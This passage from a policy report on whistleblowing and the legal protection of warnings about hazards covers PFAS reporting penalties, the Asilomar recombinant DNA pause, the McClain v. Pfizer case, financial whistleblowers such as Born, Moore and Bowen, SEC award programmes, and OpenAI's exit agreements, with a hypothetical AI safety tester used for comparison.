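3M paid a smaller penalty of $1,521,481 for 244 counts, or about $6,200 each, according to EPA's *3M Company Settlement* (2006). 3M had disclosed the violations itself under the audit agreement, which set penalties in advance at $15,000 for each late report of human data and $6,000 for each late report of other data. The company neither admitted nor denied breaking the law, and EPA made its own findings on only ten counts.

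These sums were small compared with the companies' sales. Gaber and colleagues put DuPont's revenue from PFOA at $1 billion a year, so its settlement equalled about six days of that revenue. 3M's direct sales of PFAS were about $1.3 billion in 2022, so its penalty equalled about ten hours of sales at that rate. The 3M comparison is rough because the years differ and the audit covered other chemicals too. Private and state lawsuits later cost the companies much more. 3M paid Minnesota $850 million and agreed to pay up to $12.5 billion to towns and cities with polluted water.

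The DuPont case may still have changed behaviour, since EPA reported a significant rise in industry submissions after it filed the complaint. DuPont later paid another $3.3 million over further reporting failures, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

### Thirty-nine documents

Gaber and colleagues examined how far the companies' knowledge was ahead of the public's. They read all 39 documents, dating from 1961 to 2006, in a collection that Bilott had obtained through litigation. The collection is held in the University of California library that also holds the tobacco papers. They checked each document for six tactics that earlier studies had identified in other industries, such as suppressing unfavourable research, and compared the documents with 595 papers published from 1940 to 2002, only 66 of them before 1980.

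"The Devil They Knew", a study of internal industry documents on PFAS, found evidence of four of six tactics that industries use to influence science. An internal DuPont note of 1970 described PFOA as "highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when ingested", and the study estimates that company research showed harm at least 21 years before public research did. Suppression was the most common tactic, and the study describes the industry's influence as "the production of silence" more than the manufacture of doubt. In 1991, for example, DuPont concluded that it did not have to notify the EPA about contamination around its plant because it saw no health hazard.

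The study is evidence that DuPont and 3M withheld particular results, but it can't show how often they reported a risk promptly, because the collection is small and came from a lawsuit against one of them. Some of the earliest findings also predate the reporting duty.

### Limits on PFAS now

The United States had no enforceable national limit on any PFAS in drinking water until April 2024, when EPA set limits for six of them, including four parts per trillion each for PFOA and PFOS. EPA said no level of either was safe. DuPont's own limit for PFOA had been 250 times higher. In May 2025 EPA announced it would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS but give water suppliers until 2031 to meet them, two years later than planned, and that it intended to withdraw and reconsider the rest.

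The European Union restricts PFOS and PFOA as persistent pollutants. Its drinking water rules, which took full effect for PFAS in January 2026, allow about 100 parts per trillion for 20 PFAS combined, or 500 for all PFAS together. In 2023 five European countries proposed restricting all PFAS, and the EU's chemicals agency has been assessing the proposal since then.

### Silence as a breach

Because of section 8(e), Purdy could allege not only that PFOS was dangerous but also that 3M had broken the law by sending the government an incomplete report. An illegality test can protect that second allegation even though selling the chemical remained legal. The employee still needs a reasonable belief that the company had to report, but does not have to find a rule against the hazard itself.

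The weakness is that the company first judges whether a risk is substantial, and EPA cannot check that judgement without seeing the evidence. Clearer thresholds, which industry requested when the agency revised its guidance, would help employees recognise a breach but would also show companies how much they could leave out. Thresholds also work only if someone has enough of the evidence to see that the company has crossed them. Hansen did not, because her managers withheld the toxicity results.

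The Act covers chemicals, so it would not help the tester. Some newer laws require AI developers to report certain incidents, but her company has had none. If a law copied section 8(e) for frontier models, the company might have to disclose her results even though it had followed its own safety policy. Her memo to a public authority would then allege a breach of that law. EPA's approach to deaths would help her in version A, because the model would be on the market. A law that closely copied section 8(e) could also cover version B, because EPA's definition of manufacturing includes making a chemical for research and development, but she would find it harder to show that anyone outside the company was at risk.

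Her managers would probably answer that the safeguards make the risk insubstantial, which is presumably why they overruled her. Under a procedure like the one EPA recommends, they would at least have to tell her in writing that they had not reported her results and that she was free to report them herself.

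## Early biotechnology and scientists who warned about their own work

At 3M and DuPont, managers decided what to tell the government about a hazard. In the early 1970s, molecular biologists found a possible hazard in their own experiments and announced it themselves, although no law required them to, and few of them suffered for doing so.

Scientists had learned to cut and join DNA from different organisms and copy the resulting recombinant DNA inside bacteria. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other microbes. If a strain carrying genes for cancer, a toxin or antibiotic resistance escaped from a laboratory, it might spread through the population with effects that nobody could predict.

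### From a phone call to a pause

Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put DNA from the tumour virus SV40 into *E. coli*. She described the plan to her class at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in the summer of 1971. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, phoned Berg that June to urge him not to do the experiment, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, reports that Berg saw no real danger at first, but he could not be certain that his staff were safe and suspended the work that winter.

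Mertz had already decided to drop the project. In 1972 she found a much easier way to join DNA molecules and used it to combine SV40 with bacterial DNA. When someone at a meeting asked whether she had put the product into *E. coli*, she said she had sterilised it instead.

In January 1973 Berg organised a meeting on tumour viruses at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Francis Black of Yale argued there that even five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with the benefit of controlling cancer. Berg replied in effect that scientists had no right to put people who relied on their judgement at risk. He later had his staff's blood tested for antibodies to SV40, and everyone had them, although nobody was ill.

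That June Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), told a specialist conference that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two pieces of bacterial DNA carrying antibiotic resistance and copied them in *E. coli*. Cohen had wanted to keep the result quiet until they published it. Most attendees voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government. Singer and Soll (1973), the conference's co-chairs, wrote to the academy's president on its behalf that some hybrid molecules were "potentially hazardous to both laboratory workers and the public" and asked for a study committee.

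The academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 his committee of eleven, which included Boyer and Cohen, published a letter in *Science* titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of this research, to write guidelines. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

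The committee acknowledged that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". A court that required a "substantial and specific" danger might have found the warning too speculative to protect.

### Asilomar and the 1976 guidelines

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. Most agreed that the research should resume, with precautions matched to the estimated danger of each experiment, and that scientists should not yet attempt the most dangerous ones. An NIH committee turned these recommendations into guidelines, which the agency issued in the summer of 1976.

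The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment. The physical levels ran from P1, which meant ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. P3 required negative air pressure, so that air leaked into the laboratory rather than out. Biological containment relied on weakened bacteria. EK1 was a standard laboratory strain unlikely to settle in the human bowel. At EK2, only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. EK3 used the same bacteria, but researchers also had to confirm their safety by feeding them to animals.

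The NIH could withhold grants from scientists who broke its guidelines, but it had no similar power over companies spending their own money. Critics pointed out this gap at a public hearing before the guidelines came out. Stanford, which had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method, said it would require industrial licensees to follow the guidelines. Members of Congress proposed stronger controls, but some scientists worked against the federal bills, and none passed. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret supporting the pause and campaigned against any legislation, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*.

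Funded laboratories didn't always comply either. In early 1977, UCSF researcher Axel Ullrich cloned rat insulin DNA with a carrier molecule that the NIH had approved but not yet certified for use. His colleagues discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the clones before eventually destroying them. The breach came to light only after rumours prompted the university to investigate. According to Yi, an observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time reported that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

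### Cambridge writes its own law

Cities made the first rules that could bind private firms. In 1976 Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and several of its biology professors objected. Scientists who shared their worries invited a city councillor to observe the university's internal review. A newspaper story followed in June, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, convened public hearings. The council then imposed a moratorium on recombinant DNA work and appointed a review board of local residents (Scheffler 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). Scheffler puts the moratorium at three months, while *A Controversy On Tape* puts it at six.

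The board reported in January 1977, and the council made its recommendations law. The ordinance banned P4 work, required strict conformity with the NIH guidelines and created a city committee to oversee the universities' own safety committees. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT who had also signed the 1974 letter, complained that the ordinance forbade research the NIH allowed.

The ordinance rested on the city's power to protect public health, so it applied regardless of who paid for the research. This mattered in 1980, when the biotechnology company Biogen wanted to open a laboratory in Cambridge. The city discovered that it had accidentally repealed the ordinance two years earlier, and Biogen helped to revive and revise it. Neighbouring cities had fewer rules, but the company feared that they might suddenly adopt new ones. It preferred a place where, in its vice-president's words,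 "the battle […] has been fought". Other firms took the opposite approach. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded, looked for a site where residents were less likely to demand regulation.

### Why the warning cost so little

University scientists build careers by publishing, so they had little reason to treat their findings as trade secrets. Mertz could describe an unfinished project to a class, and Boyer could announce a result before it was in print. Pollack worked for neither Berg nor Stanford and needed nobody's permission to call Berg. Berg ran his own laboratory and could stop an experiment without a manager's approval. At the 1973 conference a majority voted for the warning, so no single scientist had to take responsibility for it.

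The scientists could also send their warning to institutions able to act on it. The academy could convene experts, and the NIH could attach conditions to its grants without waiting for Congress. By contrast, the officials who might hear from the tester control neither her company's budget nor its permission to operate.

Mertz lost the most, although nobody retaliated against her. When she gave up her experiment, she lost the chance to be the first to clone a gene. Cohen and Boyer did it with DNA that did not come from a tumour virus, and the patents named only them.

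Money was already making the field less open. Stanford filed for its patent in November 1974, during the pause that Cohen and Boyer had publicly supported. Two of their co-authors refused to sign statements that they were not inventors. One of them, Robert Helling, later recalled asking Cohen about the patent at Asilomar and getting no answer. Berg also knew about the application but worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety.

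### Did the scientists define the risk too narrowly?

Baltimore opened the 1975 meeting by ruling out two subjects: genetic engineering of humans and military uses. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control research, but did not invite him. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that included Signer, argued in an open letter that such decisions "cannot be made without public participation".

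Critics see this as a way for scientists to keep control. If the only question was how to stop bacteria escaping, molecular biologists were the natural people to answer it, and legislators had less reason to intervene. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut 2025) argues that Asilomar's real legacy is a model of scientific self-regulation, not any particular rule.

Defenders can reply that Berg's committee was not trying to avoid regulation, since it asked a government agency to oversee the work. Keeping the question narrow also meant that a meeting of three and a half days could answer it. Even the Cambridge residents' board said the "philosophical issues" were beyond its remit. The National Library of Medicine says that within a few years experience had shown the dangers to be minimal, and that common rules helped the research move forward safely.

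Nobody at Asilomar could have known that the dangers would prove minimal, so the good outcome doesn't settle the argument. The critics have a stronger case about the effect of the approach than about its motive. By relying on the NIH, the scientists left private laboratories outside the federal rules, and some of the scientists then opposed legislation that could have extended the rules to those laboratories.

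### Becky McClain and Pfizer

Commercial laboratories offered their employees much less freedom to warn. Becky McClain, a molecular biologist, began working for the drug company Pfizer in Groton, Connecticut, in 1995. In September 2002 a ventilated cabinet in her laboratory began to give off a smell that made her ill. The judge in *McClain v. Pfizer, Inc.* (Bryant, 2010) quoted an email in which her supervisor said that he, a repair technician and a cleaner had also fallen ill. Pfizer changed the filters and eventually replaced the cabinet twice, but the smell lasted until August 2003. McClain said that the supervisor, despite his own complaints, told her not to make too much of safety and threatened her with a poor performance review.

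She said she learned that autumn that a colleague had been using a lentivirus, a virus from the family that includes HIV, on an open bench where she did her office work. Pfizer replied that its virus lacked the genes to replicate, and that staff had treated the cells in another building and washed them free of live virus before bringing them to her laboratory.

In January 2004 McClain received a review saying that she only partially met expectations. She went on medical leave the next month and later suffered bouts of complete paralysis, up to twelve a month. Doctors disagreed about the cause but cleared her to return in June. She wanted assurances about safety first, and negotiations dragged on. In November she complained to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Pfizer dismissed her in May 2005 for abandoning her job, two days after she asked in writing for information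 about the virus.

OSHA rejected her complaint that November and denied her appeal in March 2006, concluding that her refusal to return had given Pfizer a legitimate reason to dismiss her. She had also asked for the virus's genetic sequence to help diagnose her illness. In a published letter that omits names but matches the facts of her case, OSHA (2006) said it could not force the employer to release the sequence, which the employer called a trade secret. The employer had offered a paper copy if she signed a confidentiality agreement, and was willing to give the sequence directly to her doctor.

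McClain sued in 2006. Bryant threw out her claim that Pfizer had wilfully injured her, partly because she could not show "beyond conjecture" what had caused her illness. Two retaliation claims went to a jury. One relied on Connecticut's whistleblower statute, which uses the illegality test and protects reports to a public body. The other relied on an unusual state law that extends constitutional free-speech protection to private-sector employees. That law covers speech on matters of public concern that doesn't substantially interfere with the employee's work.

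In 2010 the jury found for McClain on both claims and awarded her $1.37 million. Pfizer argued that she had complained about personal matters, but the court held in *McClain v. Pfizer Inc* (Eginton, 2011) that workplace safety was a public concern even though she had a personal stake in it. The judge added punitive damages and legal fees, which brought the total to about $2.3 million.

Pfizer lost its appeal in December 2012, more than seven years after it dismissed McClain. Late in the case, it had cited a new Connecticut Supreme Court decision to argue that she was not speaking as a citizen. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit declined to consider the argument in *McClain v. Pfizer Inc* (2012) because Pfizer had left it out of its briefs. If a better-prepared employer raised it in time, it would be a serious problem for someone like the tester, whose job is to find dangers, even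 if California had the same law.

The verdict established that McClain's employer had retaliated against her, but not that the virus had made her ill or that the employer had broken a safety rule. After the trial, OSHA acknowledged that its rules did not clearly prescribe how biotechnology laboratories should handle infectious agents, according to Drug Discovery News' *OSHA seeks reform of lab safety standards*. The free-speech law did not require McClain to identify a violation, so it could protect a warning about a hazard that the rules did not cover.

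### Mirror life

In December 2024 a group of scientists warned about mirror bacteria, which did not yet exist. Many of life's molecules come in mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed, and living things generally use only one form of each. Mirror bacteria would be built from the opposite forms. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024) set out the danger in *Science* and was accompanied by a long technical report. Two of the scientists later explained in Think Global Health that such bacteria could resist many human immune defences and might be possible to build within 10 to 30 years. The 38 authors included two Nobel laureates, and some of the group had spent years working towards the technology.

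Like Berg's committee, they asked their own field to hold back before anyone had been harmed. They had less evidence, because Berg's colleagues could at least test existing bacteria. But they had more time, since Mertz had been close to doing her experiment when Pollack called.

Institutions have so far responded mostly with discussion. The Institut Pasteur in Paris hosted a conference on the risks in June 2025. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* describes an international summit, "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology", which the historian Luis Campos organised earlier that year for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary. Such meetings can influence what scientists and funders are willing to support, but they cannot bind private companies.

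The scientists who warned about mirror life could publish their evidence in a journal, whereas the AI company employees who signed open letters had to warn in general terms about risks whose details were confidential. A scientist at a company secretly trying to build mirror bacteria would be in a position similar to that of the AI employees. She could cite the *Science* article to show that the danger was serious, but a law that protects only reports of illegal conduct would still not cover her.

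## Finance, internal warnings and paid tips

Paul Berg's committee asked a government agency to examine the risks of recombinant DNA, and the agency agreed. In 1998 an American financial regulator tried to examine a risk in its field, but Congress stopped it. Much of the risk that led to the 2008 financial crisis was lawful at the time. No general rule prevented a bank from growing too fast or buying loans that borrowers were unlikely to repay, although lying about those loans could be fraud.

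### Brooksley Born's questions about derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Derivatives and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2025) explains. A company with a variable-rate loan can use one to swap its changing payments for fixed ones. A clearing house guarantees the deal if the company buys the derivative on an exchange, but if the company makes a private contract with a bank, known as an over-the-counter derivative, it loses money if the bank cannot pay.

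American law generally required futures and options to trade on exchanges that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) supervised. In 1993 the CFTC exempted private swaps between large, sophisticated parties if the terms were not standardised, although fraud and manipulation remained illegal. The market then grew quickly. The CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) cited an industry survey that put the notional value of outstanding contracts at $28.7 trillion in mid-1997. Notional value is the sum used to calculate payments, so it greatly overstates the money at risk. The CFTC estimated the contracts' market value at just over $860 billion.

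Brooksley Born, a lawyer, became the CFTC's chair in 1996. She recalled in Stanford Magazine's *Prophet and Loss* that Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told her early on that he saw no need for a law against fraud. In May 1998 her agency published a paper asking, among other things, whether the 1993 exemption still suited the market and whether dealers should have to register, hold minimum capital or report their trades. The paper changed no rules. In it, the agency promised that any new restrictions would apply only to future contracts, and invited evidence for loosening the rules as well as tightening them.

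Greenspan, the Treasury secretary Robert Rubin and Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), responded the same day with a joint statement expressing "grave concerns" and questioning the CFTC's jurisdiction. They said they were prepared to seek legislation. Greenspan also said that day that nobody would fully know "how vulnerable that whole structure is until we have it really tested".

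Their main argument was about legal certainty. Some swaps had become so standardised that they might fall outside the exemption, which would make them illegal futures. A party that had lost money on such a swap might then refuse to pay, so even asking whether the rules still fitted could unsettle existing contracts. In *Testimony of Brooksley Born* (1998), Born told a Senate committee that outdated rules also created uncertainty. She described a bill proposed by the Treasury that would have stopped the CFTC from acting even in a market emergency and retroactively legalised some contracts that had been illegal since 1982. Most of the risk that worried her came from exempt, and therefore lawful, swaps, but she also suspected that part of the market was already breaking the law.

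In September 1998 Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that had made huge bets with borrowed money and derivatives, came close to collapse. The Federal Reserve arranged a $3.6 billion rescue by private firms. In testimony on 1 October, Born called the episode a "wakeup call" about unknown risks (CFTC, 1998). That month Congress barred the CFTC from acting on these derivatives for six months, according to *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* by POGO, a government watchdog group. Two committee chairmen also asked the President's Working Group to study the subject, according to the record of a later U.S. Senate hearing. Three of the group's four members had signed the statement against Born's paper.

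Born left office in 1999. In November of that year the working group, now with a different CFTC chair, unanimously recommended excluding most of these contracts from the agency's authority, and Congress did so in December 2000 with the Commodity Futures Modernization Act. In September 2008 the insurer AIG needed a government rescue after selling derivatives that insured mortgage securities. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, concluded in 2011 that the 2000 Act was a key turning point on the way to it.

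It is less clear that Born's paper would have prevented the crisis. The contracts in the 1997 survey were mostly tied to interest rates and currencies, and the trade in mortgage insurance that ruined AIG grew later. The paper might have led to looser rules. But it would have given regulators information about who owed what to whom, which they lacked in 2008.

Born lost her legal power to investigate but was not dismissed, so whistleblower protection would not have helped her. A law that protected the tester's memo to a public authority would achieve little if the legislature had forbidden that authority to follow it up.

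### Paul Moore at HBOS

HBOS was a British bank formed in 2001 by the merger of Halifax and the Bank of Scotland. Paul Moore, a barrister, was its head of regulatory risk from 2002 to 2005, according to The Independent. His department checked whether the bank met the requirements of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then regulated British banks.

In 2004 Moore's team reviewed how Halifax sold its products, and he warned the board that sales were growing faster than the bank's controls could handle. He later wrote in a memorandum, reprinted in Kamakura's *A Case Study in Risk Management Failure*, that he knew the bank was "going too fast (and told them)". The chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him late that year. Moore said the bank replaced him with a sales manager who had never worked in risk management.

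Moore brought a claim under the Public Interest Disclosure Act, Britain's whistleblowing statute. HBOS settled it in 2005 for a substantial sum and required him to keep quiet, so no tribunal decided whether his warnings were protected or whether they were the reason for his dismissal. In February 2009, after Lloyds had rescued HBOS and taxpayers had put £17 billion into the combined bank, he broke his silence and gave evidence to the House of Commons Treasury Committee. Crosby, by then deputy chairman of the FSA, resigned from that post the next day.

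The Financial Services Authority (2009) replied that it and the accounting firm KPMG had fully investigated Moore's December 2004 allegations and found the bank's changes to its risk department appropriate. This counts against him, but not very strongly, because KPMG was also the bank's auditor and the FSA was defending its own supervision.

Moore warned that the bank's controls were inadequate and that a strategy of "grow assets at all costs" was dangerous in itself. FSA rules required banks to have adequate controls, so an illegality test could have covered the first warning as a report of a breach. It could not have covered the second, because no rule limited how fast a bank could grow.

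Moore's warnings also did not predict exactly how the bank would fail. They focused on sales to ordinary customers, whereas a parliamentary commission found in 2013 that the largest losses came from corporate lending. A law that protected only accurate predictions might not have protected him, although he correctly identified weak controls and a management that resisted challenge. In City AM's *HBOS risk boss says lessons of failure have not been learned*, Moore described a "threatening" culture towards people whose job was to check others' work. He argued that risk staff should not report to executives responsible for growth. The tester has the same problem, since the managers who overruled her also want to release the model.

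### Richard Bowen at Citigroup

At the American bank Citigroup, Richard Bowen supervised more than 220 underwriters, the staff who decide whether a loan meets a lender's standards. In *Testimony of Richard M. Bowen, III* (2010), he described two problems with the mortgages the bank bought from other lenders.

The first involved about $50 billion of mortgages a year that Citigroup bought from some 1,600 companies without checking each loan beforehand. Bowen's staff checked a sample afterwards, and bank policy required at least 95% to pass. Monthly reports showed that this target was being met. In mid-2006 he discovered that the reports combined two results. "Agree" meant that a loan met the bank's policy, while "agree contingent" meant that it would meet the policy if missing documents, such as proof of the borrower's income, turned up and confirmed the figures. Only 40% of the loans were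 in the first group. Another 55% lacked documents and 5% failed outright, so 60% were defective by the bank's own definition. The defect rate rose above 80% in 2007.

A missing document doesn't prove that a borrower can't repay, so the 60% figure is not an estimate of how many loans would default. But Citigroup had promised investors that the loans they bought met its standards, and investors could make it buy back any that did not. The largest buyers were Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress created to support mortgage lending. Citigroup later recorded a $493 million charge for such buyback claims.

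The second problem concerned subprime loans, which go to borrowers with weak credit. Citigroup bought these loans in large pools, and its policy required underwriters to approve at least 90% of a sample before a purchase. Bowen said a senior risk officer began overruling the underwriters in late 2006. In one pool worth more than $300 million, they rejected 716 loans and the officer changed 260 of those rejections to approvals. Citigroup bought that pool and another worth $320 million with an approval rate of 72%.

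Bowen began warning his managers in June 2006. On 3 November 2007, the day before an emergency board meeting, he emailed the bank's finance chief, its chief auditor, its senior risk officer and Robert Rubin. Rubin had opposed Born's paper when he was Treasury secretary and now chaired Citigroup's executive committee. Bowen warned of "significant but possibly unrecognized financial losses" and asked for an investigation by people outside his division, as American Banker's *Citigroup Executive Warned of Subprime Risks* also reported.

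A company lawyer phoned three days later to say that the bank was looking into it. Bowen wrote to him twice more but heard nothing until January. He concluded that the executives may not have wanted the details before they certified the bank's internal controls at year-end, but he had no direct evidence. In February 2008 the bank gave his remaining underwriting duties to other managers and put him on paid leave. That July he testified to the SEC for two days and gave it more than 1,000 pages of documents. The SEC's lawyers said they wanted him to come back but never called. He left Citigroup in January 2009 after signing a confidentiality agreement.

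Bowen testified to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in April 2010. New Economic Perspectives' *How FCIC Spurned Its One Chance at Greatness* (2015) reported that he had to cut ten pages, a third of his written statement. The commission's final report still drew on his interviews with its staff, quoting him on a decision to "hold our nose" and buy loans for which borrowers had only stated their income. Bowen's website reproduces a resolution in which the commissioners agreed to send a memorandum to the Attorney General for possible action.

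Bowen's subprime warnings were mainly about excess risk, and a bank is generally free to relax its own lending standards. But selling loans with a promise that they met a standard, while knowing that most did not, could be fraud or a breach of contract. Bowen's email warned of a danger to shareholders, but his evidence also supported an accusation of lawbreaking.

Sherry Hunt, who worked on loan quality at Citigroup's mortgage business, benefited from that distinction. She sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it. Her case concerned loans that the government had insured based on false assurances about their quality. Bowen had found a 70% defect rate in a sample of such loans to borrowers with very low credit scores. In 2012 Citigroup paid $158.3 million to settle Hunt's case, and she received about $31 million.

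### Awards under the Dodd-Frank Act

Congress extended rewards for informants to securities law in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The SEC must pay people who voluntarily give it original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with penalties above $1 million. Informants share 10% to 30% of the money collected. They can receive less if they took part in the misconduct or waited too long to report it, and more if they used the company's internal reporting system first.

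The same Act forbids employers to retaliate. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* that this protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018* (2018) suggested that the ruling helped explain a rise in tips that year. The SEC also forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting it.

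The SEC's whistleblower awards vary greatly from year to year. The agency awarded $255 million in fiscal year 2024 and $60 million in 2025, according to Outten & Golden (2026), a law firm. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reported more than $158 million across 65 awards for the year ending in September 2026. A few people receive most of the money. In mid-2026, Whistleblower Network News calculated that three people had received nearly 90% of the $88 million awarded so far that year.

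The CFTC runs a similar programme. *CFTC Grants 15 Whistleblower Awards Totaling Over $158 Million* (Fuson, 2026) covers its September awards. In November it awarded more than $11 million to another 14 people (Claims Journal, *CFTC Awards Multiple Whistleblowers Over $11 Million for Tips*, 2026). The agency Born led can now pay large sums for evidence that someone broke its rules, but it could not have rewarded a warning that the rules left out a dangerous market.

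The SEC's *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown* describes its programme as encouraging reports of "possible federal securities laws violations", but a report earns nothing unless the SEC brings a successful case. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), one informant provided enough help to qualify for an award but received no payment because the agency had not yet collected any money. Apart from interest, the award fund's only source of new money is penalties paid by violators.

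The scheme pays up to 30% of the penalties collected, so it cannot pay for a warning about a lawful hazard, even if the warning leads a company to withdraw a dangerous product. Changing the percentage or lowering the $1 million threshold would not help, because there would still be no penalty to share. The tester could receive an award only if her company had also broken securities law, for instance by misleading investors about the model's safeguards, which it has not done.

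### Do protection and rewards bring out information?

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) is the best-known study of the question. It traced who first revealed each of 216 alleged frauds that came to light between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with assets of more than $750 million. Employees revealed about 17%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Ganz and Koch cite a much higher figure of 40% for whistleblowers, so the share depends heavily on which frauds a study counts.

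In 82% of the cases where a named employee exposed a fraud, that employee reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing significant responsibilities. This figure is based on a small group and partly on the employees' own accounts, and it excludes anyone who kept quiet for fear of the same treatment.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales also found signs that financial rewards encourage employees to report fraud. Healthcare companies do much of their business with the government, so employees who expose fraud there can often claim a share of the money recovered under the False Claims Act. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

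Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) isolated the effect of money better by using appeals court rulings that made False Claims Act rewards more attractive in some parts of the United States than in others. They found that higher expected rewards led to more lawsuits, with no evidence of a rise in meritless ones. The government also joined a larger share of the suits, and that share should have fallen if the money had mainly attracted opportunists.

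Rewards may also deter fraud. Berger and Lee (2022) compared companies newly exposed to paid tips by the Dodd-Frank Act with companies that already faced similar incentives under state laws. They estimated that the Act reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22% among the newly exposed companies. But researchers can only count frauds that somebody detects, and Dyck, Morse and Zingales later estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light.

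In a laboratory experiment by Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), students played employers, employees and prosecutors. When employees could obtain protection simply by claiming to believe that their employer had done wrong, they made more reports, but the reports were less informative to prosecutors. Any danger test that relies on an employee's belief could have the same problem, although the students didn't risk their careers by making a false report.

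A public authority that accepts tips needs staff to read them. The SEC received about 27,000 in fiscal year 2025, roughly 12,000 of them from two people. It barred five people from its programme for repeatedly making frivolous award claims. These figures don't show how many tips were false, since an honest tip can also be useless. Reports of dangers would probably be harder to assess than reports of fraud.

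These studies measure fraud, which is easier to verify than a lawful hazard. The tester's claim that a model could help attackers disable hospital networks, for example, may remain disputed for years. The findings suggest that people respond to money and to the risk of retaliation, and this probably applies to warnings about dangers too. But the findings can't show whether rewards for such warnings would attract as few false reports as rewards for fraud tips do.

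### Paying for a warning when nobody has broken the law

Governments could instead fine companies for failing to report a danger and pay the informant from the fine. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act already requires companies to report such dangers for chemicals. If Dodd-Frank's award of 10 to 30 percent had applied to DuPont's $10.25 million penalty for failing to report information about PFOA, informants could have shared between $1 million and $3.1 million. Payment would still depend on the company breaking the law, so an employee whose tests revealed a danger would receive nothing if her company reported the results promptly, although the authorities would then already have the warning.

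A government could also pay fixed awards from general taxation. South Korea's law on public-interest reports allows awards for reports that benefit the public without bringing in money, although the reports must still concern breaches of listed laws. For lawful hazards, an agency could pay when a warning leads it to issue a rule or an emergency order. The award would then depend on politics, and someone who had warned the CFTC about derivatives in 1998 would have received nothing because Congress had forbidden the agency to act. An expert panel could instead judge whether the information was new, accurate and important when the person gave it. The panel would need access to confidential evidence, and employees would have some incentive to exaggerate.

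Replacing lost income would create less incentive to invent a danger than paying for tips, because people would only recover what they had lost. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that employees made more workplace safety complaints when American states raised unemployment benefits, which reduce the income people lose if they are fired. Those complaints concerned danger rather than fraud, but they went to an agency with safety rules to enforce, so they are not evidence about lawful hazards.

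Such a fund need not be very large. At the median Anthropic engineer's pay of about $557,000 a year, replacing two years' income for ten dismissed employees would cost about $11 million, or 7% of what the SEC awarded in fiscal year 2026. The fund would still need a way to decide who had lost a job because of a warning, and employers would rarely admit to dismissing someone for that reason.

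## Warnings from inside AI companies since 2024

Several employees of AI companies went public with their worries in 2024, when few rules covered the risks that concerned them. Like the tobacco scientists, they had signed agreements that limited what they could say, and the first big dispute was about those agreements.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and safety at OpenAI for two years. He resigned in April 2024 because he thought the company was neglecting safety in its hurry to develop more capable systems. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case history by AIWI, a Berlin group that supports AI whistleblowers, describes what followed.

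OpenAI was asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company and never to mention that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused, or later broke the agreement, risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. In May he wrote on the online forum LessWrong that the equity he had given up was about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets estimated it at $1.7 million to $2 million. He was now free to criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still barred him from publishing what he had learned there.

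More than 500 people may have signed exit agreements of this kind. Outsiders had not heard of the agreements because the people who knew the terms had promised not to discuss them.

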